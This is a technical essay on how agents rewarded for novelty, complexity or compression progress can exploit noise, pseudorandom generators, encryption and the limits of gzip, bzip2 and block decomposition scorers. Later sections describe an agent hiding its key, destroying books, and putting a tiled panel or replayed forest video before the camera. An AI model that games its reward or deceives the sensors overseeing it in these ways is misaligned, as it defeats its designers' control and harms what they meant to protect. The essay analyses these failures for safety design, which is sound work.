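The researchers found another accidental trap in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which the player drives through mazes robbing banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. An agent using inverse dynamics features kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite, which exploded at times it could not predict. When the researchers subtracted the predicted variance from the same agent's reward, it avoided the trap.

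*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett et al., 2023) separates noise from novelty once the outcome is known. One network extracts from the outcome whatever the agent could not have predicted, such as which way a coin landed. The predictor receives this information as an extra input, so the coin flip causes no error, and the errors that remain come from what the agent has not yet learned. If the extracted information described the whole outcome, every prediction would be trivially correct, so training also pushes it to be independent of the situation and action that led to the outcome.

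### Why information gain ignores noise

Theorists had already worked out which curiosity rewards would draw an idealised agent to noise. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposed an agent whose only aim is to explore its world completely. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau acknowledged that the agent works only in deterministic worlds, where the same action in the same circumstances always has the same result. In other worlds, it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

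A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν), the agent's degree of belief in it, and gives every possible observation e a probability ν(e). The agent's overall probability for e is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e).

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, compares three rewards for an agent that assigns weights to hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule after each observation to shift weight towards those that predicted it best. The Square agent receives −ξ(e) and the Shannon agent −log ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability the agent gave to observation e, so for both the reward is highest when the observation seemed least probable. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) agent receives its information gain, the entropy of the weights before the observation minus their entropy afterward.

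An observation can be improbable because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis is itself random. The Square and Shannon rewards count both, while information gain counts only the first. The table compares these rewards for an agent about to see one coin toss.

| What the agent believes | Expected Shannon reward | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The coin always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal odds | 1 bit | 1 bit |
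| The coin is fair, and the agent is certain of this | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The coin is fair or always lands heads, with equal odds | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits |

In the first row, neither hypothesis is random, and the two rewards agree. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds more generally that the Shannon reward and information gain coincide in deterministic environments.

The third row mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The coin has an even chance of being fair, and a fair coin has 1 bit of randomness, so 0.5 bits of the expected surprise are noise. The other 0.311 bits are what the agent expects to learn about the coin.

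The total information gain over an agent's lifetime is also limited. The entropy left after one observation is the entropy before the next, so the gains add up to the agent's initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. An agent that starts with 1 bit of uncertainty can earn at most 1 bit in total. A Shannon agent earns 1,000 bits by tossing a fair coin a thousand times, and its total has no upper limit if it keeps tossing.

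In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined the KL agent and proved that it does not treat noise as information, even when its hypotheses include every random process that a computer could simulate. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes.

Aslanides and colleagues ran all three agents in small mazes containing a dispenser that paid out at random 75 per cent of the time. The agents did not value the payouts themselves. In one version, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once they had found it, only its payouts remained unpredictable, and the Square and Shannon agents stayed beside it. The KL agent had nothing more to learn and moved at random. In another version, the agents also had to learn the layout, and the KL agent explored considerably more than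 the others. In one run, it found the dispenser early, moved on, and had seen over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

The designers of these agents present them as models of ideal behaviour rather than practical software. Keeping a weight for every hypothesis is feasible in a maze of a hundred squares, but it takes a great deal of computation when the observations are camera images.

### Measuring learning progress at scale

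In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement and sought a way to measure it with little computation. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next observation and is updated at regular intervals. The other predicts the error that the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is the logarithm of this predicted old error minus the logarithm of the actual new error. If an update halves the error in some part of the world, the agent receives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, for going there. For the coin, the old and new errors are both 0.25, so the reward is 0.

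The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero when there is no gain. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality is only a lower bound, so the reward could still be large when the gain is small. Most of the support for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

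In one test, the networks saw pairs of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by the same zero, and a one was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A reward that resists noise should end up equal for both kinds of pair. Learning Progress Monitoring brought both rewards to zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps and favoured the random pairs for part of that time.

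The researchers also used a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Their agent did best in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 places with a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room and 1,340 with a button that showed random photographs. Without noise, the best method was EDT, which reached 1,276. EDT rewards the agent for observations that are far from those it remembers from the same episode.

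The most complete comparison used *Mountain Car*, a simulation of a car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. They did this with and without an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. EME, in the table, is another method based on distances between states.

| Method | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Drop |
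|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage to noise, but four other methods explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied by 14.6 percentage points around the average. The aleatoric mapping agent, which had held up well in its inventors' tests, lost more than half its coverage here. Each of these methods has looked strongest in the paper that introduced it, so independent comparisons would be more informative than either set of results.

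Hou and colleagues report that their agent scored best in four of six comparisons on Atari games with a similar noisy button. In *Space Invaders*, their agent lost 3.9 per cent of its score when noise was added, while EME, the best method on that game without noise, lost its entire score.

### What carries over to complexity rewards

None of these experiments rewarded agents for the state of the world, so we can only infer what they imply for complexity rewards. The most relevant evidence is probably from *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Bank Heist*, where agents found sources of randomness that nobody had planted and stayed there although the rest of the game was open to them. An agent rewarded for entropy or compressed size would have at least as strong an incentive to look for noise, and it could also make its own.

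The remedies are harder to transfer. Suppose a camera photographs the test plot once a day, and an agent receives one of three rewards for the image. The entries below assume the agent has watched the plot for a very long time, and they follow from the reward definitions and the compressed sizes given earlier.

| What is on the plot | Compressed size | Prediction error | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
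| Blank field | about 1,000 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, laid once | about 1,000,000 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, tossed again every day | about 1,000,000 bits | the maximum | 0 |
| Pseudorandom tiles, new every day | about 1,000,000 bits | the maximum, unless the agent finds the seed | 0 |
| Living forest | about 585,000 bits | whatever wind and animals leave unpredictable | 0 |
| Fabricated pattern, laid once | whatever the maker chooses | 0 | 0 |

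An agent rewarded for prediction error gains nothing from noise that stays in place, because it can memorise the tiles, but the same tiles give an agent rewarded for compressed size the full million bits every day without more work. Complexity rewards are therefore easier to game with noise than the curiosity rewards in these experiments.

Information gain resists noise because the reward eventually falls to zero for everything, including the forest. Practical curiosity rewards fade too. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the reward's disappearance as the predictor adapts as a serious drawback of random network distillation. A structure-preservation reward cannot use this defence, because it has to keep rewarding the agent for the same forest.

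A designer could reward only changes in the complexity score, so that the agent gets nothing once the score stops changing. If a decrease subtracts as much as an equal increase adds, the agent's total reward would be the final score minus the initial one. Replacing the forest with noise would then add about 415,000 bits once and nothing afterward, which is still more than the agent would get for leaving the trees alone.

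Subtracting the noise, as the aleatoric mapping agent does, looks more promising, because a scorer could in principle leave the random part of an image out of its total. But that agent learns how random something is by comparing many outcomes with its predictions. A scorer that receives a single image of the plot would have to identify the random part from the pixels alone.

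## Can a compressor tell the output of a short program from noise?

A scorer has to recognise randomness before it can leave the random part of an image out of the score. No practical program can do this reliably if modern encryption is as strong as cryptographers believe. Encryption relies on short programs whose output looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key. An agent could use such a program to choose the tiles for the test plot, and a compressor would give them the same score as noise.

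### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a program G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. The same seed always gives the same output, so the output contains no more randomness than the seed.

The generator is secure if no efficient test can tell its output from coin tosses. A test is any program T that reads a string and either accepts or rejects it. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length n. Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, gives the exact condition. For every efficient test T and every power q,

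|Pr[T accepts G(seed)] − Pr[T accepts n coin tosses]| ≤ 1/n^q

for all sufficiently large n. The left side is the test's advantage. It is 0 for a test that guesses and close to 1 for a test that is nearly always right. In a secure generator, the advantage of every efficient test shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction.

A compressor that shortened the generator's output would break this condition.

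1. Run the compressor on a string, and accept the string if it shrinks by more than 20 bits.
2. The earlier counting argument for programs also applies to compressed files, so this test accepts coin tosses less than once in a million tries.
3. Suppose the compressor shrinks the generator's output by more than 20 bits half the time. The test's advantage is then almost 1/2, so the generator is not secure.

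The argument covers any efficient compressor, however it works, including ZIP, neural networks used as compressors and compressors not yet invented.

Zimand's version also covers programs that only estimate K and are sometimes wrong. His generator turns a seed of at most n^(1/3) bits into n bits, and his test accepts a string if its estimated complexity is at most n^(1/2). For a gigabyte, which is 8 billion bits, the seed has at most 2,000 bits and the threshold is about 89,000, so the complexities of pseudorandom and random strings are far apart. Suppose an efficient program comes close to K 99 per cent of the time on an even mixture of pseudorandom and random strings. The test would then accept at least 57 per cent of the pseudorandom strings and at most slightly more than 45 per cent of the random ones, which is a large enough gap to break the generator.

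### One gigabyte from a 256-bit key

Suppose an agent seeds a pseudorandom generator with a random 256-bit key and produces a gigabyte of output. A program that prints this file needs the key, the file's length (33 bits) and the generator's code. If the code takes 4,000 bits, which is only a rough guess, the file's Kolmogorov complexity K is at most about 4,300 bits. A compressor would reduce the file only to about 8 billion bits, nearly two million times as much.

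Anyone who has the key can confirm the short description by running the program. Anyone else has to search among 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 10⁷⁷, which would take a machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average. The search is an ordinary computation that is certain to end, so the difficulty comes from the time it takes and not from the incomputability of K.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. The security condition also covers only what happens as n grows, so it guarantees nothing about a particular generator with a 256-bit key. Engineers trust the ciphers in use because years of attacks have failed to break them.

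### The digits of π and Rule 30

Ordinary compressors can't tell the output of some simple programs from noise, even when the programs use no secret. For instance, a ZIP-type compressor searching the first million binary digits of π finds no repeated runs long enough to help. It can shrink the decimal digits, stored as text, from 8 bits each to about 3.4, but that saving comes entirely from the file using only ten symbols, and random decimal digits shrink equally well.

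Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a grid of black and white cells that a fixed rule fills in row by row. Write 1 for black and 0 for white. Each new cell depends on three cells in the row above:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. From a single black cell, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any pattern that a ZIP-type compressor could use.

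Neither example is pseudorandom in the strict sense, because a test can compute π or run Rule 30 and compare the result with the string. A designer could build both tests into the scorer, but the agent could then start at a later digit, switch to the square root of 2 or begin Rule 30 from a different row. The designer would need a new test for each family of programs, and no efficient test can tell the output of a secure generator from noise.

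### What this does to the reward

Suppose the agent covers the million-tile plot with pseudorandom tiles. A reward equal to the exact K would fall to a few thousand bits, less than 1 per cent of the 585,000 bits in the forest's compressed image. The agent would have no reason to replace the trees with such tiles, although real noise would still increase its reward. But no program can compute K, and an efficient scorer that uses an upper bound scores the tiles at about a million bits. The agent's reward therefore rises by about 71 per cent, just as it would for noise.

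An agent might prefer pseudorandom tiles to real noise because it needs only 256 coin tosses for any number of tiles, which helps in a simulated world with little randomness. If a storm scatters the tiles, the agent can also use the key to restore the pattern exactly.

The key is also a short proof that the tiles are simple. An agent rewarded for complexity would lose most of its reward if it showed the scorer the key, so it does best to hide or delete it. Offering other people a prize for shorter descriptions would not help the designer, because those people would also have to search for the key.

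A different measure, such as epiplexity or logical depth, might avoid the problem. Epiplexity is low for pseudorandom data because an observer with limited computing time can extract almost no structure from it. Logical depth is in principle low for any output that a short program computes quickly.

### The Liu–Pass theorem

Kolmogorov complexity becomes computable if we limit the program's running time. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a function chosen in advance, such as n². A computer can find Kᵗ(x) by running every program up to about n bits long for t(n) steps each. This search always ends, but for a string of only 1,000 bits it means running about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

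Kᵗ depends on the choice of t. Running Rule 30 for a million rows fills in about 10¹² cells, so the middle column has a low Kᵗ if t allows several trillion steps. If t allows only two million steps, the direct method is too slow and Kᵗ may be close to a million bits.

Liu and Pass (2020) showed in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the difficulty of computing Kᵗ is tied to the existence of one-way functions. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, every efficient program almost always fails to find an input that produces f(x). Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Secure pseudorandom generators and secure private-key encryption each exist if and only if one-way functions do.

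The theorem applies to any polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε > 0 is a constant. One-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is *mildly hard on average*, meaning that, for some polynomial p, every efficient program gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings once n is large enough.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a length ℓ and a string of code, runs the first ℓ bits of the code as a program, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Inverting it on the pair (ℓ, z) means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z. Anyone who could do this could compute Kᵗ(z) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one succeeds. The inverter may sometimes fail, but every n-bit string z comes up with a probability not far below 1/2ⁿ, so rare failures can spoil the result for only a few strings.

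The other direction starts from the argument that a program for Kᵗ could separate pseudorandom strings from random ones. But a program could be right about most strings and still be wrong about every pseudorandom one, because pseudorandom strings can be so rare. For example, a generator with a 256-bit key produces at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible gigabyte files. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that lengthens its seed by only a small multiple of log n bits and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that a program with few errors must be right about many of them.

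The theorem doesn't prove that one-way functions exist, which Liu and Pass regard as the most important open problem in cryptography. It also doesn't cover unlimited running time. The 2026 paper *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* stresses that the task is to find a time-bounded description length, not to certify randomness without a time limit.

For a designer, the main limitation is that the hardness is mild and concerns uniformly random strings. If p(n) is n², a program could be right about all but one in a trillion of the million-tile images. Even a program that ignores the image and always returns n is within about 20 bits of Kᵗ for all but roughly one in a million of them. An error of 20 bits would hardly affect the reward, so the theorem alone doesn't show that an agent can game it. The large errors come from pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do.

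Zimand's theorem is closer to the case of an agent that chooses the images. One-way functions exist if and only if some efficient source produces strings that are hard to compress, meaning that for some constant c, every efficient compressor gives a length that differs from K by at least c log² n bits on more than 1 per cent of the source's output. The source in the proof outputs either pseudorandom bits or real noise, depending on a coin toss, and an agent laying tiles could do the same.

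If one-way functions did not exist, every efficient source would have an efficient compressor that usually came close to K, at least for infinitely many string lengths. A designer could then hope to build an accurate scorer for a given agent's tiles, but there would be no secure encryption.

### An encrypted library and a block of noise

Valuable data can also look like noise. Suppose an agent encrypts a library of one gigabyte of plain text by flipping each bit wherever the matching bit of a pseudorandom stream is 1. Applying the same stream again restores the text.

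If the stream came from real coin tosses, the encrypted file would also be uniformly random, because each bit would have an even chance of being flipped. If an efficient test could distinguish a library encrypted with a pseudorandom stream from noise, anyone with a copy of the library could use that test to tell the generator's output from coin tosses, by encrypting the library with the stream in question and running the test on the result. So if the generator is secure, no such test exists.

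The table uses the earlier figure of 23 per cent for Wikipedia text compressed with LZMA2. A megabyte (MB) is 8 million bits.

| One-gigabyte file | Exact K | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Only zeros | a few dozen bits | about 1 MB or less |
| Pseudorandom output | at most about 4,300 bits | about 1,000 MB |
| Library in plain text | about 230 MB or less | about 230 MB |
| The same library, encrypted | at most about 4,300 bits more than the plain text | about 1,000 MB |
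| Coin tosses | almost certainly about 1,000 MB | about 1,000 MB |

An agent rewarded for compressed size would more than quadruple its score by encrypting the library. Overwriting it with noise would earn the same score, so the reward gives the agent no reason to keep the key or the books.

If a designer gave no reward for anything that looks like noise, encrypted archives that people use every day would also score zero, and the agent would lose no reward by wiping them. An efficient scorer given only the file has to score the archive and the noise alike, however the designer sets the reward.

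### Yudkowsky's objection to compression progress

An agent rewarded for complexity gains by hiding the key. Schmidhuber's goal of compression progress instead rewards an agent for every bit newly saved on stored observations, so the agent gains when the key is revealed. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) expects such an agent to be drawn to science and art.

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) covered live. Yudkowsky recounts in *Unforeseen maximum* that he objected during the question period. He said the goal would lead an agent to build a device that generates a secret key, encrypts a regular stream of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The device has to generate the key itself, because an agent that already knew the key could compress the stream from the start.

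When the key appears, the stored data for a gigabyte of encrypted 1s shrink from 8 billion bits to about 4,300. The agent receives the difference as reward, and the device starts again with a new key. The agent can't save more bits than it has stored, so its total lifetime reward can't exceed the number of bits it has observed. The device yields over 99.9999 per cent of that maximum. Science would yield less, since much of what an agent observes in nature is either already familiar or truly random.

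Boredom doesn't protect the agent from this trap. Schmidhuber's agent loses interest in data that seem likely to remain incompressible, given its experience so far. But after the device has revealed a few keys, the agent has reason to expect the next stream to become compressible too.

In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a later talk, Yudkowsky uses the exchange to illustrate a general problem. A designer thinks of a few good ways to score highly and assumes the best of them gives the highest possible score, but the agent searches through options that never occurred to the designer. The example shows that an agent could maximise compression progress without gaining any understanding worth having, but it doesn't show that understanding the world is worthless.

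Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, partly answers a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk, in which an agent stores 2n pseudorandom bits and then obtains the n-bit seed. Looks points out that the agent's gain depends on how the reward accounts for running time.

If only the length of the compressed data counts, the agent doesn't need to know the seed. It can store about the first n bits of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one generates those bits, then outputs the whole sequence. Learning the seed would therefore make the compressed data hardly any shorter.

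Schmidhuber also proposes adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that saving one bit counts as much as halving the time. Under this measure, Looks estimates that revealing the seed would gain the agent only about log n bits, which seems too low. The search takes about n · 2ⁿ steps, whose logarithm is n + log n, and the stored prefix adds n bits. Knowing the seed reduces the total from 2n + log n to about n + log n, a gain of n bits. For the gigabyte, the gain would still be only about 256 bits instead of 8 billion.

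But Schmidhuber's method computes the reward by running the old and new compressors on the stored data, and no real agent could finish a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys. Looks accepts that the objection still applies to agents with limited computing power, the kind compression progress is meant for.

In ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, two strings contain almost equal amounts of information about each other, so an encrypted file of regular data contains the information needed to find its key. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) reports a theorem by Longpré and Mocas that this symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist.

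*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines the goal in terms of time-bounded complexity, which in theory avoids the encryption problem. Time-bounded complexity counts how long a program takes to run, but not how long it takes to find, and a short program containing the key exists before the device reveals the key. By this definition, the encrypted file is simple from the beginning, and the key brings no progress. But a real learner can't find that program, so it would still save 8 billion bits when the key appeared. Herrmann and Schmidhuber are most interested in observations that allow shorter descriptions of data the agent already has, and the key is one of these.

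Looks suggests weighting kinds of data differently, with no weight for pseudorandom sequences and some weight for books or images of faces. The designer would then have to list what matters, which a complexity reward was supposed to make unnecessary. The weights might not stop the agent, because the device could encrypt books instead of 1s. Once the key was revealed, the agent would earn its reward for recovering text that was readable before it was encrypted.

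## How can an agent exploit the weaknesses of a particular compressor?

If a secure pseudorandom generator exists, no efficient compressor can compress its output. But an agent whose reward comes from one known compressor can use much cruder patterns, some of which a person would recognise at a glance. Each compressor detects only a few kinds of regularity, and it gives any other pattern the same score as noise.

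### The gzip window

The common compressor gzip uses DEFLATE, a two-stage method that Deutsch (1996) describes in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*.

1. The program reads the file from start to end and checks whether the next few bytes have already occurred within the previous 32,768 bytes, which form its window. If they have, it writes a back-reference, a pair of numbers giving the length of the match (3 to 258 bytes) and its distance. In "strawberry strawberry", the second word becomes "copy 10 bytes from 11 bytes back". Bytes without a match stay as they are.
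2. The program then gives short codes to the most common bytes, lengths and distances, and longer codes to rare ones.

Suppose an agent generates a block of 64,000 random bytes and writes it a thousand times. When gzip reaches each later copy, the matching bytes are 64,000 bytes back, almost twice as far as its window reaches, so it treats the copy as new data. The second stage saves nothing either, because no byte value is noticeably more common than another. This format adds at most 0.015 per cent to data it can't compress, so the score is about 64 megabytes. A program containing the block and a loop would produce the same output but take up only about 64 kilobytes.

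A compressor with a larger window gives a very different score. If gzip could look back over a megabyte, each later copy would take about 250 back-references of roughly two bytes each, and the whole file would shrink to about 0.6 megabytes. LZMA2, which can search back over many megabytes, should bring the file even closer to 64 kilobytes.

The agent can respond by making the random block longer than the new window. This works until the window is as long as the recording. A window that long is easy to provide for the test plot, whose image takes up 125,000 bytes, but hard to provide for a day of uncompressed high-definition video, which takes up about 13 terabytes.

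An agent rewarded for compressed size could score just as highly with plain noise, so the compressor's window matters more if the designer has ruled out noise, for example by accepting only readable text. According to Deutsch, English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3. A library of a thousand different books of 64 kilobytes each would score between 21 and 26 megabytes, and so would a thousand copies of one of them. The agent would lose almost no reward by destroying 999 books and replacing them with copies of the last one, and its reward would rise if it kept the book that compresses worst.

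### Blocks in bzip2, and tests on real files

The compressor bzip2 cuts a file into blocks of up to 900 kilobytes and compresses each one separately. Within a block, it lists every rotation of the text, sorts them alphabetically and keeps the last letter of each. This brings identical letters together, so "drdobbsdrdobbs" becomes "oobbrrssddddbb", which later stages can shorten.

Within a block, bzip2 can find repeats almost regardless of how far apart they are, but it cannot use anything from an earlier block. The agent's 64-megabyte file takes up 72 blocks, and bzip2 must encode the same random bytes again in each one. The file therefore scores at least 4.6 megabytes, far less than with gzip but still about 70 times what a short program needs. If the agent repeats a random stretch longer than a 900-kilobyte block, bzip2 finds no repetition.

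These limits also cause errors when nobody is trying to exploit them. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005), by Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega, tested compressors on a task where the right answer is known. The normalized compression distance measures how different two files are by compressing them together. When a file x is compared with itself, the distance is

(C(xx) − C(x)) / C(x),

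where C is the compressed size and xx is the file written twice. A good compressor should give a value near 0, because the second copy adds no information. A value near 1 means that the second copy cost as much as the first.

*Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification* (Cebrián Ramos, 2007) also reports the tests, which used the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of 18 files that includes books, computer programs and a picture. The researchers compared the first n bytes of each file with themselves and increased n. With gzip, the distance stayed between 0 and 0.1 until n reached 32 kilobytes, then jumped to about 0.9 and rose slowly towards 1. With bzip2, it was usually between 0.2 and 0.3 while both copies fitted into one block, and between 0.25 and 0.9 when they did not. PPMZ, which has no such window or block, had no size limit.

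| Compressor and setting | Compressed size, as a share of the original | Largest combined size of the two files |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, best compression | 32% | 64 KB |
| bzip2, fastest | 29% | 100 KB |
| bzip2, best compression | 27% | 900 KB |
| PPMZ | 25% | no limit |

The compression shares differ by only a few percentage points, so a designer who chose a scorer by how well it compresses ordinary files would not notice the large differences in range. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* reports that when gzip compared a text of about 39,000 words with itself, the distance was 0.97458, as if the two copies were almost unrelated. Borbely (2015) notes that the largest file in the Calgary Corpus is under a megabyte and that most uses of the distance have involved fairly small files. Camera recordings are much larger and would routinely exceed the compressors' ranges.

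### Reading order and disguised copies

A compressor like gzip reads a scene as a single line of bytes, so the designer has to choose an order for the pixels. In a colour image 12,000 pixels wide and 12,000 high, with three bytes per pixel, each row fills 36,000 bytes. When gzip reads row by row, the pixel directly above the current one is therefore already outside the window. An agent could paint vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and in a random colour. Every row would be identical, but gzip would score the image at the full 432 megabytes. If gzip read column by column, it would find 12,000 runs of a single colour and return about half a megabyte. Reading in both orders and taking the lower score would catch the vertical stripes, but diagonal stripes would still score high in both.

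The agent can also disguise the copies, because gzip finds only exact repeats of whole bytes. On the test plot, one byte holds eight neighbouring tiles. Suppose the agent lays 33 rows of random tiles, then repeats them down the plot, shifting each copy one more tile to the right and wrapping tiles from the right edge round to the left. Each shift changes how the tiles fall into bytes, so a copy matches an earlier one only after eight shifts. The two are then 264 rows, or 33,000 bytes, apart, just beyond the reach of gzip's window. The agent therefore gets the full score of a million bits using only 33,000 coin tosses.

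In a greyscale image with one byte per pixel, an agent needs only 130 random pixels to exploit gzip. The agent repeats this strip and makes each copy one shade lighter than the last, with white wrapping round to black. There are 256 shades, so the original strip returns after 256 copies, or 33,280 bytes. However long the agent continues, gzip can shorten only a few accidental matches. A designer could catch this pattern by subtracting from each pixel the one 130 places earlier, which always gives one shade. But the designer would have to know that the agent was using this trick and the length of the strip.

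### The block decomposition method

*A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016) argues that popular compressors detect only statistical regularities such as repetition. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2015) notes that for strings of less than a few hundred symbols, the compressed file is often longer than the original.

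Their alternative starts from the probability m(x) that a randomly chosen program prints the string x. K(x) provably equals −log₂ m(x) up to a constant, so strings that many short programs print have low complexity. To estimate m(x), the researchers ran many small Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape, and counted how often each string came out. A string that makes up 1/1,024 of the output scores 10 bits. The run for machines with five internal states and two symbols covered about 9.7 trillion machines and took 450 days of computing.

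This approach, the coding theorem method, finds some patterns that compressors miss. For example, the string 001010110101 has low complexity because many small machines print it, even though it looks random. The method takes so much computation that it only works for very short strings. *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems* (2017) put the limit for complete tables at 12 symbols.

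For anything larger, the block decomposition method cuts the object into small blocks and looks each one up in the table. It then adds up, over all the different blocks,

BDM = Σ (CTM(block) + log₂ n),

where CTM(block) is the value from the table and n is the number of times that block occurs. A block that occurs 1,024 times therefore adds only 10 bits more than a block that occurs once. The distance between copies makes no difference, so gzip's window problem disappears.

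But the formula leaves out the order of the blocks. Zenil and colleagues point out that if the blocks do not overlap, every way of shuffling them gets the same score. An agent could cut the forest's image into squares of four by four pixels, sort them by the number of black pixels and lay them out as tiles. The new image would get the same score as the forest. Overlapping blocks reduce this problem but inflate the score. In one example, a string of 18 alternating digits gets 57.6 bits, more than three times its length.

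An agent could also exploit the discount for repeated blocks. The test plot holds 62,500 blocks of four by four pixels, and there are 65,536 possible blocks. In a field of noise, some blocks occur several times by chance and others not at all, so only about 40,000 different ones appear. The agent could instead number the possible blocks and place the first 62,500 in order, without repeating any. This arrangement scores about 50 per cent more than noise under the formula, although a short loop can print it.

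On larger scenes, almost every possible block appears, after which the score barely rises. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation*, note that if the table is fixed, the part of the total that comes from distinct blocks has an upper limit. They also fault the method for counting closely related blocks separately, such as a block and its mirror image across the diagonal, or its negative. Their new version can describe one block as a transformation of another, which might catch the orderly list too. They prove that finding the best set of such descriptions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They present a plan for building the estimator, not a finished program.

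### Taking the smallest of many scores

Every lossless compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), so a designer can run several and keep the smallest result. Recording which compressor was used adds only log₂ k bits for k compressors, or 4 bits for a choice of up to 16. Apart from those bits, adding a compressor can never make the bound worse.

The table applies this to four 64-megabyte files. The "large window" column is for the hypothetical version of gzip that can look back over one megabyte.

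| File | gzip | bzip2 | Large window | Smallest score | Short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KB of noise, repeated 1,000 times | 64 MB | at least 4.6 MB | 0.6 MB | 0.6 MB | about 64 KB |
| 2 MB of noise, repeated 32 times | 64 MB | 64 MB | 64 MB | 64 MB | about 2 MB |
| Pseudorandom output | 64 MB | 64 MB | 64 MB | 64 MB | under 1 KB |
| Noise | 64 MB | 64 MB | 64 MB | 64 MB | none |

The minimum eliminates the first exploit but not the second, which none of the three compressors catches. A fourth compressor with a window of several megabytes would catch it, but the agent could then look for a pattern that escapes all four. If the agent can see its score, it can search by trial and error, while the designer must discover each pattern before adding a compressor for it. Adding compressors may still help, because an agent with limited skill might not find a pattern that escapes them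 all. But if the pseudorandom generator is secure, adding efficient compressors will not lower the scores in the last two rows.

Simply adding the block decomposition method to the set would not work, because its score ignores the order of the blocks and can fall far below K(x) for a large scene. The scorer would then always choose that result and give low scores to forests and noise alike. Adding the bits needed to record the order would make the description complete, but noise would again score highest.

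### Putting a panel in front of the camera

A scorer works from a recording of the world, so the agent can change the recording instead of the world. A camera with a 60-degree field of view sees a width of about 1.15 metres at a distance of one metre. A panel of that width, placed at that distance and covered in random tiles just over a millimetre across, would fill a row of a thousand pixels as completely as tiles covering the whole plot. The agent could put up the panel in minutes, and felling the forest behind it would then not reduce the agent's reward.

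An agent could fool even a much better measure than compressed size. If a future scorer ranked a living forest above noise and every fabricated pattern, the agent could cover the panel with a photograph of the forest or replay an old video on a screen. More cameras, moving cameras and inspections on foot would make the deception harder, since the agent would have to keep all the images consistent, but it would still be possible because the scorer would still be working from recordings.

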